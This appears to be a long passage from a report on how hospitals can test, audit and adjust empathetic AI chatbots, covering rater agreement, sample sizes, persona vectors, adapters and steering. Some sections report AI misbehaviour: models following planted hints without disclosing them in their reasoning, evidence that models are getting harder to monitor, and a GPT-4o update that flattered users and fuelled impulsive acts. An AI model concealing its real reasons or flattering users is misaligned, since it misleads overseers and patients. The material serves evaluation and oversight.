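Even after training together, experts can disagree about whether a reply is empathetic or accurate. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists a detailed scoring guide and 90 minutes of joint practice, then had them rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. An ICC below 0.40 counts as poor, and the psychiatrists' ratings scored 0.20 for empathy, 0.20 for correctness and 0.09 for whether the reply was clear about its limits. They disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicide.

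Interviews explained some of the low agreement. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 for clarity about limits, because almost none reminded the user that they were talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are reasonable, but averaging them gives a score that reflects neither psychiatrist's view. Some of the low agreement may also be statistical, because the ICC falls when the replies are all of similar quality.

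A hospital has to decide, as policy, whether every reply must say that software wrote it, because hiring more raters won't settle a disagreement about standards. Raters should then judge only whether each reply includes that statement.

Raters agree much more when they know exactly what to look for. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters had an ICC of 0.82 when judging which defined stage of recognising the problem a model had reached, but only 0.37 when judging emotional support. The experts in Kumar and colleagues' study had a median kappa of 0.76 on EPITOME's explorations, which raters can spot by looking for questions, but 0.29 on interpretations, where they had to decide whether a reply showed understanding. Even a narrow question needs a definition, as the raters in the delusions study barely agreed on a simple flag about referral.

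### Classifiers and language models as judges

Software can score thousands of replies overnight, which no panel of clinicians will do. As part of a study of activation steering, Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, tested several automated raters on replies from three small models. Two language models acting as judges agreed well on warmth, with a Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, between 0.70 and 0.84. They agreed less on whether the reply showed understanding, with alphas of 0.44, 0.24 and −0.02, depending on which model had written the replies.

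A classifier trained on EPITOME's Reddit data was also unreliable at scoring understanding. It never gave the middle score for interpretations across 617 test replies, so a weak line such as "I understand how you feel" had to be scored as showing either no understanding or strong understanding. Jisun then wrote 16 pairs of equally warm replies, in which one reply named the person's particular experience and the other was generic. The classifier scored the specific reply higher in only 11 pairs, which could easily be chance. Six human volunteers, given a similar task, did no better than guessing on either understanding or warmth.

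This is a problem for anyone buying a medical chatbot. Warmth is the easiest quality to measure, but models already produce plenty of it, and the instruments are worst at measuring the quality that patients probably miss most.

Other results are more encouraging. Kumar and colleagues found a median kappa of 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, about the same as among the experts, and 0.59 on interpretations. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) reports ICCs between people and a model of 0.60 to 0.75 on four aspects of empathy, with the highest on interpretations, but notes that measures used for clinical decisions should conventionally exceed 0.75. In both studies, people wrote the replies being judged. Replies from language models may be harder to tell apart because they are so alike, which would explain why Jisun's judges struggled,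 but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

A model can agree well with experts on average and still be poor at detecting a particular fault. Gemini's agreement with the experts on whether a reply dismissed the person's emotions was only 0.17, far below the experts' agreement with one another. A hospital would very much want to catch dismissive replies.

Srinivasan and colleagues also tried five language models as judges of the RECAP replies. The models' scores correlated only weakly with the fellows', at 0.09 to 0.26. The correlation was strongest on whether a reply recognised the patient's emotions, while scores for completeness and trustworthiness were essentially unrelated to the fellows'. These low correlations are not entirely due to the models. If the fellows' rank correlation with each other, 0.20, is a fair guide to their reliability, even a perfect judge would correlate with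 their average score at only about 0.58.

All five judges scored replies too high, GPT-4o-mini by 1.3 to 1.9 points out of 5. Some judges also gave longer replies higher scores. In Jisun's data, an extra 50 words added about a third of a point to GPT-4o's seven-point rating for understanding. A vendor could therefore raise its chatbot's empathy score by making its replies wordier.

Generous scoring matters less when the same judge compares two versions of a system. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that four model judges ranked other models similarly for empathy (ICC 0.73 to 0.91) but often disagreed on the actual scores (0.29 to 0.74). The uncertainty ranges were wide, but a model judge is still more believable when it scores a new version above the old one than when it gives a system 4.2 out of 5, and a contract shouldn't use that kind of absolute score as a pass mark.

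### A test a hospital can run

The same test works for a fine-tuned system and a prompted one, because it looks only at replies. Clinicians begin by writing questions that have a clear right answer, and they write down what a correct reply must contain before anyone sees the system's output. They then prepare four versions of each question:

| Version | Example message |
|---|---|
| Plain | "I had chemo last week and my temperature is 38.5°C. What should I do?" |
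| With sadness | The same, plus "I feel so low today." |
| With a false belief | The same, plus "I think it's just the chemo." |
| With both | The same, plus both sentences |

These additions matter because they widened the accuracy gap in the Oxford warmth experiment. The rest of the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the old and new versions of the system on identical messages with identical settings, and store every reply with its version number. If there is no old version, use the same system without its empathy instructions or training.
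2. Remove the version labels and shuffle the replies.
3. Have two clinicians mark each reply against the written answer. They should record whether it gives the necessary advice, whether it corrects the false belief, and whether it claims an action that nobody took. A third clinician settles disagreements.
4. Have different people judge the tone, by comparing the old and new replies to the same message. If the replies differ much in length, record that too.
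5. Read 50 replies from the new version in a row and count how many open the same way.

Different people should score accuracy in step 3 and tone in step 4. Jafari and colleagues found that their psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of harm were almost interchangeable, which suggests that raters form one overall impression and base all their scores on it.

Every rater, human or machine, should pass a short trial before judging replies. Jisun gave raters pairs of replies where the better one was known in advance, and drew no conclusions from those who couldn't pick it out. A hospital can write twenty such pairs in an afternoon.

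| Judge | Job in the test | What the trial should include |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or former patients | Whether the reply feels kind and addresses their worry | Pairs of similar length, one generic and one specific |
| Clinicians | Whether the reply is correct and safe | Replies with planted errors, some of them very warm |
| Classifier | Rough counts of warmth across thousands of replies | Weak stock phrases, which it may score as strong |
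| Language model | Whether the new version is warmer than the old, with people checking a sample | Dismissive replies, and padded copies of good ones |

For live chat, the hospital should also put some of the test questions late in long conversations. It should keep the questions private, because if a vendor trains a model on them, the next test will measure how well the model memorized them.

### How many questions are enough

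Suppose the old version gets 20% of questions wrong, and the hospital wants to notice a rise of 7.43 percentage points, the average increase after warmth training in the Oxford experiment. The usual standards are 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five, and a 5% significance level, meaning that it would raise a false alarm one time in twenty if nothing had changed. If each version answers a separate set of questions, the number needed per version is approximately

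n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old error rate, p₂ is the new one, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.2743:

n = 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.199) ÷ 0.0743² ≈ 510

So the hospital needs about 510 questions for each version. With 50, it would detect the rise only about one time in seven, and would probably report that the new version was just as accurate.

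Giving both versions the same questions, as in the procedure above, usually makes the number of questions needed much smaller. That number then depends on how often one version is right and the other wrong on the same question. If 10.4% of questions went from right to wrong with the new version and 3% went from wrong to right, about 190 questions would be enough. If the two versions' mistakes were completely unrelated, about 510 would still be needed. A small pilot would show which case is closer to the truth.

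The four versions of a question don't count as four questions, because a system that doesn't know the fever rule will probably fail all of them. With 190 questions, four versions of each and two systems, each clinician has 1,520 replies to mark, which takes about 25 hours at a minute each. That is a lot of time, but it costs far less than training most models. A hospital that can't spare the time should keep the messages with both sadness and a false belief and drop some of the others. Larger effects take fewer questions to detect. The gap for sad users in the Oxford experiment was 11.9 points, and from the same starting rate of 20%, the hospital could detect a gap that size with about 210 questions per version, even without pairing.

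Two versions can differ in accuracy even when a test finds "no significant difference". If each version got 20% of its answers wrong on a separate set of 510 questions, the true difference in error rates could still plausibly be nearly 5 percentage points in either direction. Before the test, the hospital should decide how large a rise in the error rate it would accept. It should then check whether the upper end of the plausible range is below that limit.

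Failures in emergencies need a separate count, because the acceptable number is close to zero. When a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. A chatbot that handles 100 out of 100 fever messages correctly might still fail 3% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 messages without a mistake.

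## Tracing why the system gave a reply

Testing measures how often a hospital's system goes wrong, but a patient who complains is asking about one reply. If the chemotherapy patient who read "You'll be feeling better soon" complains after feeling worse, the hospital has to find out where that sentence came from. The common view is that it can do this only if the system's empathy comes from a prompt rather than from training.

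### The argument from unreadable weights

Srinivasan and colleagues argue against fine-tuning because no one can read a model's weights as instructions. They say that when a fine-tuned model writes "It must be frightening", nobody can tell whether it detected fear in the patient's message or simply learned that kind replies contain such phrases. They call this a critical limitation in medicine.

A model that has only learned an empathetic phrase behaves differently from one that recognizes fear. The first will use the phrase on patients who aren't frightened, and will miss patients who express fear in an unusual way. Just looking at a model's weights won't show which of these it has learned to do.

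An auditor can still test whether "It must be frightening" is a response to the patient's fear or a stock phrase. They can write two versions of the chemotherapy patient's message, one in which the patient is scared and one in which the patient is just as sick but relieved by a good scan, and generate 50 replies to each. If the phrase appears equally often in both sets, the model has learned to use it whether or not the patient is scared. If it appears only for the scared patient, the auditor can remove the word "scared" and leave the rest of the message unchanged to see whether the model was reacting to that one word. These tests show whether the reply varies with the patient's state, which is what the hospital needs to know, though they don't show what recognition amounts to inside a machine.

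The argument also applies to prompted models, whose weights are just as unreadable. A line such as "Acknowledge the patient's feelings before giving advice" explains why a reply acknowledges some feeling, but not why the model picked fear over sadness. Srinivasan and colleagues more or less accept this. Early in the paper they complain that no one can determine whether current AI systems in general recognise patients' differing needs or just produce language that sounds empathetic. Their remedy is staged reasoning, which doesn't help a hospital whose prompt has no stages.

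A prompted model also has a default tone from its provider's training. If the promise of recovery came from that training and not from the hospital's prompt, the auditor usually can't trace it any further, because the provider keeps the training data private.

The paper's only citation for the claim that trained empathy is opaque is a 2020 study of software that detects diabetic eye disease. That study may show something about how clinics cope with opaque software, but it isn't evidence about language models trained on counselling dialogues.

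### What an auditor can get hold of

Each method leaves its own evidence, provided that somebody kept it.

| What the auditor asks | Fine-tuned model | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| What was supposed to produce the empathy? | The training dialogues, and notes on what the team removed | The full prompt and its version history |
| Which version wrote this reply? | The checkpoint or adapter file | The prompt version and the provider's exact model version |
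| What did the empathy work change? | Replies to the same messages before and after training | Replies to the same messages with and without the instructions |
| What happened in this conversation? | The logged messages and reply | The logged messages and reply, with any intermediate stages |

Prompting's advantage in the last row is smaller than it seems, because Empathy-R1 also writes out intermediate stages and any system can log what patients send it.

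In the first row, the prompt has a clear advantage, because an auditor can read it in five minutes, while nobody is going to read 100,000 dialogues. An auditor can search the dialogues, though, and if "feel better soon" appears in 3,000 of the replies, the corpus is the obvious source to suspect. That isn't proof, because the phrase was surely in the original model's training data too.

An auditor can get closer to proof with the third row. If the hospital uses an adapter, the auditor can run the patient's message 50 times with it and 50 times without it. If the promise appears in 14 replies with the adapter and in none without it, the fine-tuning is responsible. The same experiment works on a prompt if the auditor deletes one line at a time. In RECAP's final prompt, for example, an auditor might well start with the line "Be encouraging while remaining realistic".

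Deleting one line at a time can miss a cause. If two lines each push the model towards optimism, removing either one may change nothing, and the auditor could wrongly clear both. Removing suspicious lines together as well as separately can help avoid this mistake.

This problem is harder with fine-tuning. The adapter test shows that training caused the promise, but not which dialogues were responsible. To find out, the team would have to remove the suspected dialogues and retrain, perhaps several times, which could take days. Deleting a line from a prompt takes seconds, so prompting's main advantage for an auditor is that it saves time and money.

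### Measuring traits inside the model

A hospital that holds the model's weights can also measure what goes on inside it. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which make up its internal state. Persona vectors, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, rely on the finding that a personality trait tends to correspond to a direction in that state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how software can find the direction automatically, given only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It compares the model's activations when the trait is present with its activations when the trait is absent:

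v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

To see how strongly the trait shows in some other text, the auditor takes the activations h for that text and measures how far they lie along v:

score = (h · v) ÷ |v|

Here h · v means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |v| is the length of v.

A real model's lists contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the activations average (5, 6) in warm replies and (2, 2) in cold ones. Then v is (3, 4), with length 5. If the original model's activations average (2, 3) on the hospital's test messages, its warmth score is (2 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ 5 = 3.6. If the fine-tuned model's activations average (5, 4) on the same messages, its score is (5 × 3 + 4 × 4) ÷ 5 = 6.2, so fine-tuning has raised the warmth score by 2.6.

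A hospital would expect that, since it paid for it. Checking for unwanted traits, such as the sycophancy in the Oxford warmth experiment, is more useful. A team could build a vector for sycophancy, score the model before and after training, and investigate any large rise before patients use the new version.

The team can also apply the vector to the training data. It runs each dialogue through the original model, scores the helper's replies for sycophancy, and has a clinician read the 200 highest-scoring replies. The clinician could then remove the worst examples before the model learns from them. The textbook describes persona vectors as a tool for monitoring a model's traits as well as controlling them, so a hospital could keep measuring sycophancy once the system is live.

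An auditor can't tell from a high warmth score why the model promised recovery. If the "warm" replies used to build the vector happened to be longer than the replies they were contrasted with, the score may also partly measure length. A single empathy score could rise because the model became gushing while its understanding stayed the same, so separate vectors for warmth and understanding would be better.

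Persona vectors also work on prompted models, but only if the hospital runs the model itself rather than renting it through an interface that returns only text. So a hospital that fine-tunes an open model can inspect more of its system than one that writes prompts for a rented model, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument that weights are unreadable.

### Are the written reasons the real ones?

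RECAP and Empathy-R1 try to make this tracing unnecessary by having the model write down its interpretation of the patient. An auditor who sees "Anxiety: 0.95" above a reply about anxiety will naturally assume that the score led to the reply. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if the answer depends on it. They test this by changing the reasoning, or the facts it mentions, and checking whether the answer changes.

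Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran such tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. They gave each model 100 multiple-choice questions from medical exams and asked for an answer with its reasoning. Then they blanked out one reasoning step at a time and asked again. Blanking out a step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. For ChatGPT, it improved answers more often than it harmed them, while the other two models showed no clear difference.

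They also added hints to the questions, such as "The correct answer is option B". When the hint was wrong, the models still chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did. When an explanation left out the hint, an auditor would have found only a medical argument for the hinted answer. Patients often supply such hints, for example by saying "I think it's just the chemo".

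In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to list the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 exam questions. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question in turn, and the answer changed only 23.3% of the time. Deleting a symptom changed the answer least often, at 19.2%.

It is easy to read too much into these percentages, because both studies removed one thing at a time and so would count a conclusion supported by several findings as unfaithful. For example, a good doctor who hears about chills and a raised white cell count will probably suspect an infection without hearing about the patient's fever, but the fever is still relevant when the doctor does hear about it. This may be why Bolla and colleagues found that correct answers depended on the cited concepts less than wrong answers did (21% against 40%), although they suspect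 shortcuts. The hint results are harder to explain this way.

Faithfulness also varies with the situation. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions that were not designed to mislead the model. It was less common in models trained to reason, but still occurred. A vendor's evidence that a model reasons faithfully on exam questions is therefore only weak evidence that it will do so when replying to frightened patients.

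Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale.

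This research is mainly about catching autonomous agents that misbehave, which matters much more than bedside manner, but the ability to reason without writing anything down is relevant here too. A model that can do competition mathematics this way can presumably detect that a cancer patient is frightened without first filling in a list of emotions. It will still fill in the list if the prompt requires one, but the reply may depend less on the list as models improve.

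### What happens when someone edits a step

RECAP differs from ordinary written reasoning because it puts its emotion profile into the prompt for the final reply, so the profile definitely reaches the model. How much the profile affects the reply is still uncertain.

The best evidence comes from *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), although it has nothing to do with empathy. The researchers had 12 open models complete two-part tasks. In one task, a model marked a student's chemistry answer by ticking items on a checklist and then gave a total score. The researchers changed some of the ticks and asked for the score again. Because the score is the sum of the items, they knew what the new score should be.

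Researchers counted how often a model's answer matched its own checklist, and how often it matched both that checklist and an edited version. The gap is the share of cases in which the model looked consistent until someone changed a step. On three of the four tasks, the average gap was 18 to 23 percentage points. In a fact-checking task, for instance, the models matched their own intermediate answers 72% of the time but passed both checks only 49%.

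The gap was largest where a model could answer from the original question without using the intermediate step. In one task, models had to trace a short computer program line by line and then state its output. The largest model matched its own trace 74% of the time but passed both checks only 16% of the time, apparently because it could work out the output directly from the program. In RECAP, the model could bypass the profile in the same way, because the prompt for the final reply also contains the patient's whole message.

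The models generally followed edits that introduced an error more reliably than edits that fixed one. This is a problem for correcting a system, because a clinician who changes an emotion profile will nearly always be trying to fix an error.

Somov and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to tell the models firmly that the edited version took priority, which had mixed effects. In one 8-billion-weight model, the strongest wording raised the share passing both checks from 52% to 63% on the chemistry task but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Another remedy, using ordinary software to calculate the result from the checklist, worked far better and nearly closed the gap. Software can't calculate a tone of voice, but it can handle some of the actions that should follow from a profile. If a nurse ought to phone every patient whose fear is rated "very-likely", code should arrange the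 call rather than leaving that decision to the language model.

The third remedy was fine-tuning models on pairs of responses, one that followed the edit and one that ignored it. This raised the same model from 52% to 73% on the chemistry task but didn't help on fact-checking. So fine-tuning can make a model's visible steps more trustworthy, and a hospital that rejects it for the sake of transparency gives up one way to improve transparency.

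All of these tasks had a single right answer, and the researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the models that had it. The size of the gap for a warm reply from a current model is unknown. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that the direct clinical test so far, by Afolabi and colleagues, covers only multiple-choice questions, and calls for extending it to free text.

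### Changing anxiety from 0.95 to 0.25

Srinivasan and colleagues write that RECAP makes it possible to check whether changing a rating predictably changes the tone of the reply, but they report no experiment in which they changed a rating. Their comparisons with plain prompts show that the whole procedure affects the replies, but not that the ratings themselves do, because the final prompt also explicitly asks for empathy, validation and gentle guidance.

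A hospital can run the missing test itself. The tester copies the final prompt for the chemotherapy patient from the log and changes only the anxiety rating, from 0.95 to 0.25. The patient's message, the other six ratings, the model version and the settings stay the same.

The tester should first look at the text the model receives. In the prompt printed in the RECAP paper, the person "is likely experiencing" whatever the software inserts next, but the paper doesn't show how the software turns ratings into words. If the software lists every emotion with its number, the prompt will describe the patient as likely experiencing anxiety at 0.25, which is nearly a contradiction. If it lists only the likely emotions, the prompt will leave out anxiety. These two edits could easily give different results.

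The same prompt produces different replies by chance, so the tester generates perhaps 100 from each prompt and shuffles them. Someone who doesn't know which prompt produced which reply then marks whether each one mentions anxiety, using a list of words agreed in advance. The list should include "worried" and "anxious" but not "frightened", because fear is still at 0.95.

Suppose 92 of the 100 replies mention anxiety at the original rating and 35 do at the lower one. The difference is 57 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is

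1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.11

or 11 points either way, so the rating clearly affects the reply. Now suppose the figures are 92 and 88. The difference is 4 points with a margin of about 8, which is compatible with no effect at all. In that case the model is taking the patient's anxiety from the message, and a clinician who corrects the profile is adjusting a dial that may not be connected to anything.

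If the rating does have an effect, the tester should try all five levels, because "predictably" ought to mean that mentions of anxiety rise steadily from 0.05 to 0.95. The tester should also check whether the medical content changes. If the advice to call about a temperature of 38°C appears in every reply at the high rating but in only 90 at the low one, the rating affects the medical advice as well as the tone.

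A weak effect might not be a fault. The patient wrote "I'm scared this won't get any better", and a model might reasonably give that message more weight than a profile that contradicts it. An override matters most when the clinician knows something that isn't in the message, so the test needs a second case, such as a patient who hides their distress by writing "I'm fine really". A nurse who took that patient's tearful phone call yesterday would raise fear from 0.25 to 0.95. If the replies stay cheerful after that change, the override doesn't work in the cases where the hospital needs it.

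Hospitals that run their own model have a quicker method. *LIFT* (2025) measures how far an answer depends on a reasoning step by changing the step and calculating how much less probable the original answer becomes. Applied to an emotion profile, that gives

dependence = log p(reply | message, profile) − log p(reply | message, edited profile)

If the natural log-probability of the stored reply is −80 with the original profile and −83 with the edited one, the difference of 3 means the reply is about 20 times less probable after the edit. A difference near zero means the model is about as likely to write the same words with either profile. This comparison needs no raters or repeated replies, but it applies only to the exact wording of one reply, so it can't show what the model would have written instead.

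Srinivasan and colleagues say that causal tests of this kind are impossible when a model goes straight from message to reply. Such a model does have no rating to change, but an auditor can still change the message, the prompt or the adapter. With Empathy-R1, the auditor could also rewrite the first layer of reasoning and let the model continue. This would be well worth doing because Yao and colleagues trained Empathy-R1 partly on reasons that another model had composed to fit existing answers.

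### The record for one reply

All these tests start from the exact text that went into the model. Most hospitals will want to run them weeks after the event, so they need a record of that text made at the time.

| What to store | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The conversation so far, and anything the software looked up in the patient's record | The model may have taken the error from there |
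| Every prompt exactly as the software sent it, with the blanks filled in | A template doesn't show what the model received |
| The exact model version, plus fingerprints of the weights and any adapter if the hospital runs them | A product name can cover several versions |
| The settings, including the one that controls randomness and the strength of any adapter | The same prompt behaves differently under other settings |
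| Every intermediate output, in order | The auditor needs the profile that the model used, not a new one |
| The raw reply, any changes by filters or staff, and the text that the patient received | Someone may have added the promise afterwards |
| The time, and links to the training data and test results for that version | The auditor can then check whether other patients got the same promise |

A fingerprint here is a short code that software calculates from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. An auditor can use it to confirm that the adapter on the server today is the one that generated the reply in March.

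The system's intermediate outputs should be saved when it replies, because regenerating them later may produce different ones. Bolla and colleagues put each question to the same model ten times and compared the clinical factors it listed. On average, any two lists had only 3% to 14% of their factors in common, depending on the model, although five of the six models gave the same answer more than 80% of the time. Different wording for the same factor may account for some of the mismatch. Even so, an emotion profile regenerated after a complaint could be a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the original reply.

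Lack of storage isn't a good reason to go without these records either. If the prompts and outputs for one RECAP reply come to 40 kilobytes of text, a hospital that answers 1,000 messages a day will collect about 15 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. The record contains everything the patient wrote, so it needs the same protection as the rest of their notes.

An auditor can see what happened from the record, but also needs a working model to find out why. Once a provider retires a model, nobody can rerun the patient's message with a line deleted or a rating changed. A hospital that rents its model should run these counterfactual tests while the model is still available and file the results with the model version tested. It should also test the record before a complaint arrives by picking a reply from last month and asking someone who didn't build the system to work out which version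 wrote it, what text the model received, and what the patient finally read.

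## Changing the emotional tone after deployment

Suppose several patients complain about the same reply from a hospital's AI system. Each had written in fright while waiting for biopsy results, and the system answered, "Most biopsies come back fine, so try not to worry." Some of them then learned that they had cancer. The sentence may be true of biopsies in general, but a frightened person can easily take it as a promise, and the hospital wants the system to stop writing it.

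Before anyone changes the system, the hospital should measure how often this happens. Staff could take 200 messages from patients awaiting results and count the replies that predict a good result. They also need some messages that deserve reassurance, such as a question about a small bruise after the biopsy. Without those, a change that made every reply cold would look like a success.

There are four ways to change the tone, and the hospital's choice depends largely on who runs the model.

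| Remedy | Who can do it | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the prompt | Whoever controls the prompt, which may be the hospital or only the vendor | Restore the old text |
| Retrain the model | A team with the training data, and either the weights or a provider that still offers fine-tuning | Return to the previous version, if someone kept it and can still run it |
| Scale or remove an adapter | Whoever runs the model, if the adapter is a separate file | Restore the old strength |
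| Steer activations | Engineers who run an open model and can alter the software around it | Set the steering strength to zero |

### Editing the prompt

Staff should first delete the prompt's lines one at a time and rerun the messages to see whether any line is responsible. If the cause is "Reassure anxious patients", they could replace it with "If a result is pending, acknowledge how hard the wait is, say when the patient will hear, and do not predict the result." This is better than "Be less reassuring", which would also affect the patient with the bruise. If no line is responsible, the habit probably comes from the model's weights, but the new instruction may still suppress it.

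Retesting should take much longer than the edit, which takes minutes. Staff should rerun both sets of messages, and clinicians should recheck the medical content, because changing "Empathic" to "Extreme Empathic" in one prompt made a model add many more medical facts of its own. Two side effects are especially likely. The model may apply the new line too widely and avoid discussing a result that has already arrived. Or it may replace the statement about most biopsies with "I'm sure you'll get through this", which is much the same promise.

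Repeatedly editing a prompt won't fix everything. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ohio State University tried Epic's drafting tool in primary care. Analysts started with Epic's suggested prompt and borrowed ideas from other hospitals. After each revision, the clinicians in the pilot read 30 to 200 drafts and discussed them with the analysts. Over six months, the team revised the prompt five times for general messages and four times for clerical ones, such as requests for paperwork. They stopped partly because the later revisions made little noticeable difference.

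Two physicians then reviewed 201 drafts from the last two rounds of each kind. They counted strengths and problems separately, so one draft could have both.

| What the draft had to do | Drafts with a strength | Drafts with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Build rapport | 87 | 35 |
| Suggest next steps | 73 | 39 |
| Ask for information | 43 | 60 |
| Give information | 43 | 89 |
| Respond to emotion | 9 | 17 |

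The reviewers marked drafts on emotion only when it was relevant, which wasn't often. When it was, the drafts handled it badly about twice as often as they handled it well. One patient described living for years with the emotional effects of a condition, and the draft didn't mention them. Altogether, 148 of the 201 drafts had at least one problem.

The most common information problem was that the draft left out what the patient had asked for. The model couldn't see clinic notes, and no instruction can make up for that. The tool ran on GPT-3.5, so a current model would presumably do much better with the same prompts, but it would still lack the notes. Two physicians left the pilot early, and the rest voted unanimously against adopting the tool.

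The biopsy replies have the same limit, since the model can write "You should hear by Thursday" only if the software gives it the date.

### Retraining the model

If the model's habit of over-reassuring patients comes from fine-tuning, the hospital can try to remove it by correcting the training data. The team finds replies in the training dialogues that predict good results and rewrites them to acknowledge the wait without making a prediction. It then trains a new version from the original model, because editing the dialogues doesn't change a model already trained on them. If the team uses preference training, it can pair each corrected reply with the over-reassuring one.

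Continuing to train the current version on a few hundred corrected replies would be quicker, but the model may overlearn the correction and answer every worried patient as if they were waiting for a biopsy result.

Either way, the team needs to repeat every test it ran before launch, including the emergency messages, because new weights can change any reply. Retraining is therefore hard to justify for one bad sentence if an instruction can stop it. It makes more sense when an instruction hasn't worked, or when the same problem appears in many kinds of conversation.

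### A prompt patch and a rollback at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI had to correct a model's tone quickly, and it used both a prompt edit and a return to older weights. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out a retrained version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

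The prompt edit went out on the night of the decision, and the rollback finished about two days later. The rollback was this quick only because the older version still existed, and training a corrected one would have taken longer. A hospital that runs its own model for a few thousand patients could probably switch back in minutes if it had kept the old files.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, published the wording of the prompt before and after the patch. The old version told the model to "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one told it to "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user" and to avoid flattery. Willison at first thought the "vibe" line was the cause, but later reported that OpenAI had confirmed it wasn't. Prompts are easy to blame because they are easy to read, and an auditor who stopped at the suspicious line would have wrongly ruled out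 the weights as the cause.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes had each looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes rewarded replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. A hospital that trained a model on patients' satisfaction ratings could make the same mistake, because patients awaiting a biopsy result would much rather hear that the result will be fine.

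OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A hospital that fixes the biopsy replies should therefore keep its 200 messages and rerun them before releasing any later change.

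A hospital can respond to the biopsy complaint in the order OpenAI followed, editing the prompt the same day and making a slower correction to the weights if the edit isn't enough. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, also promised changes to both training and system prompts.

### Turning an adapter down

If the hospital trained the model for empathy with a LoRA adapter and kept the adapter in a separate file, an engineer can reduce the adapter's correction without further training by lowering s, the number that scales it. At s = 0 the correction disappears, leaving exactly the original model.

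The team should test several adapter strengths, such as 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and zero, on the same messages, because halving the strength doesn't halve the reassurance. In the simplest case, suppose the original model gives the word "fine" a probability of 5% at some point in a reply, and the adapter multiplies the odds by 20, raising the probability to 51%. Halving the adapter's effect on the model's internal score for that word multiplies the original odds by the square root of 20, about 4.5, giving a probability of 19%. In a real model, the adapter's changes also pass through many layers, so the result is harder to predict.

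The main side effect of scaling down an adapter is that it weakens everything the adapter learned. If the same training taught the model to comfort patients and to tell them when to call for help, the model will do less of both. A team that expects to adjust the tone could train one adapter for warmth and another for medical content, then scale only the first. It would still have to test them together, because each adapter changes the inputs to the other's later layers.

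Some teams merge an adapter into the model's other weights to make the model simpler to run. They can undo the merge and turn the adapter down only if they kept the original weights or the adapter file. A hospital that fine-tunes through a provider's service may get access to the finished model but no adapter file, so it should ask about this before training.

### Steering the model's activations

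In activation steering, the software adds a fixed list of numbers, v, to the model's internal state at one layer, h, each time the model writes a token. A strength α scales the push:

new h = h + αv

Ha and colleagues made v in much the same way as a persona vector, from 100 replies that showed one component of empathy and 100 that didn't. They tried several layers and found that layer 15 worked in all three models.

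In the two-number example used earlier for persona vectors, v was (3, 4) and the fine-tuned model's average state was (5, 4), which gave a warmth score of 6.2. Steering with α = −0.5 changes the state to (5 − 1.5, 4 − 2), or (3.5, 2), and lowers the score to 3.7. That is close to the original model's score of 3.6, but the steered state is still different from the original state, which was (2, 3). Two models can have the same warmth score and still behave differently, so a hospital has to test the replies as well as the score.

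To address the biopsy complaint, the hospital could build v by contrasting replies that predict a good result with equally warm replies that don't, then steer the model away from such predictions. It shouldn't use a general warmth vector, because warmth isn't the problem.

#### How far steering moved empathy in 2026

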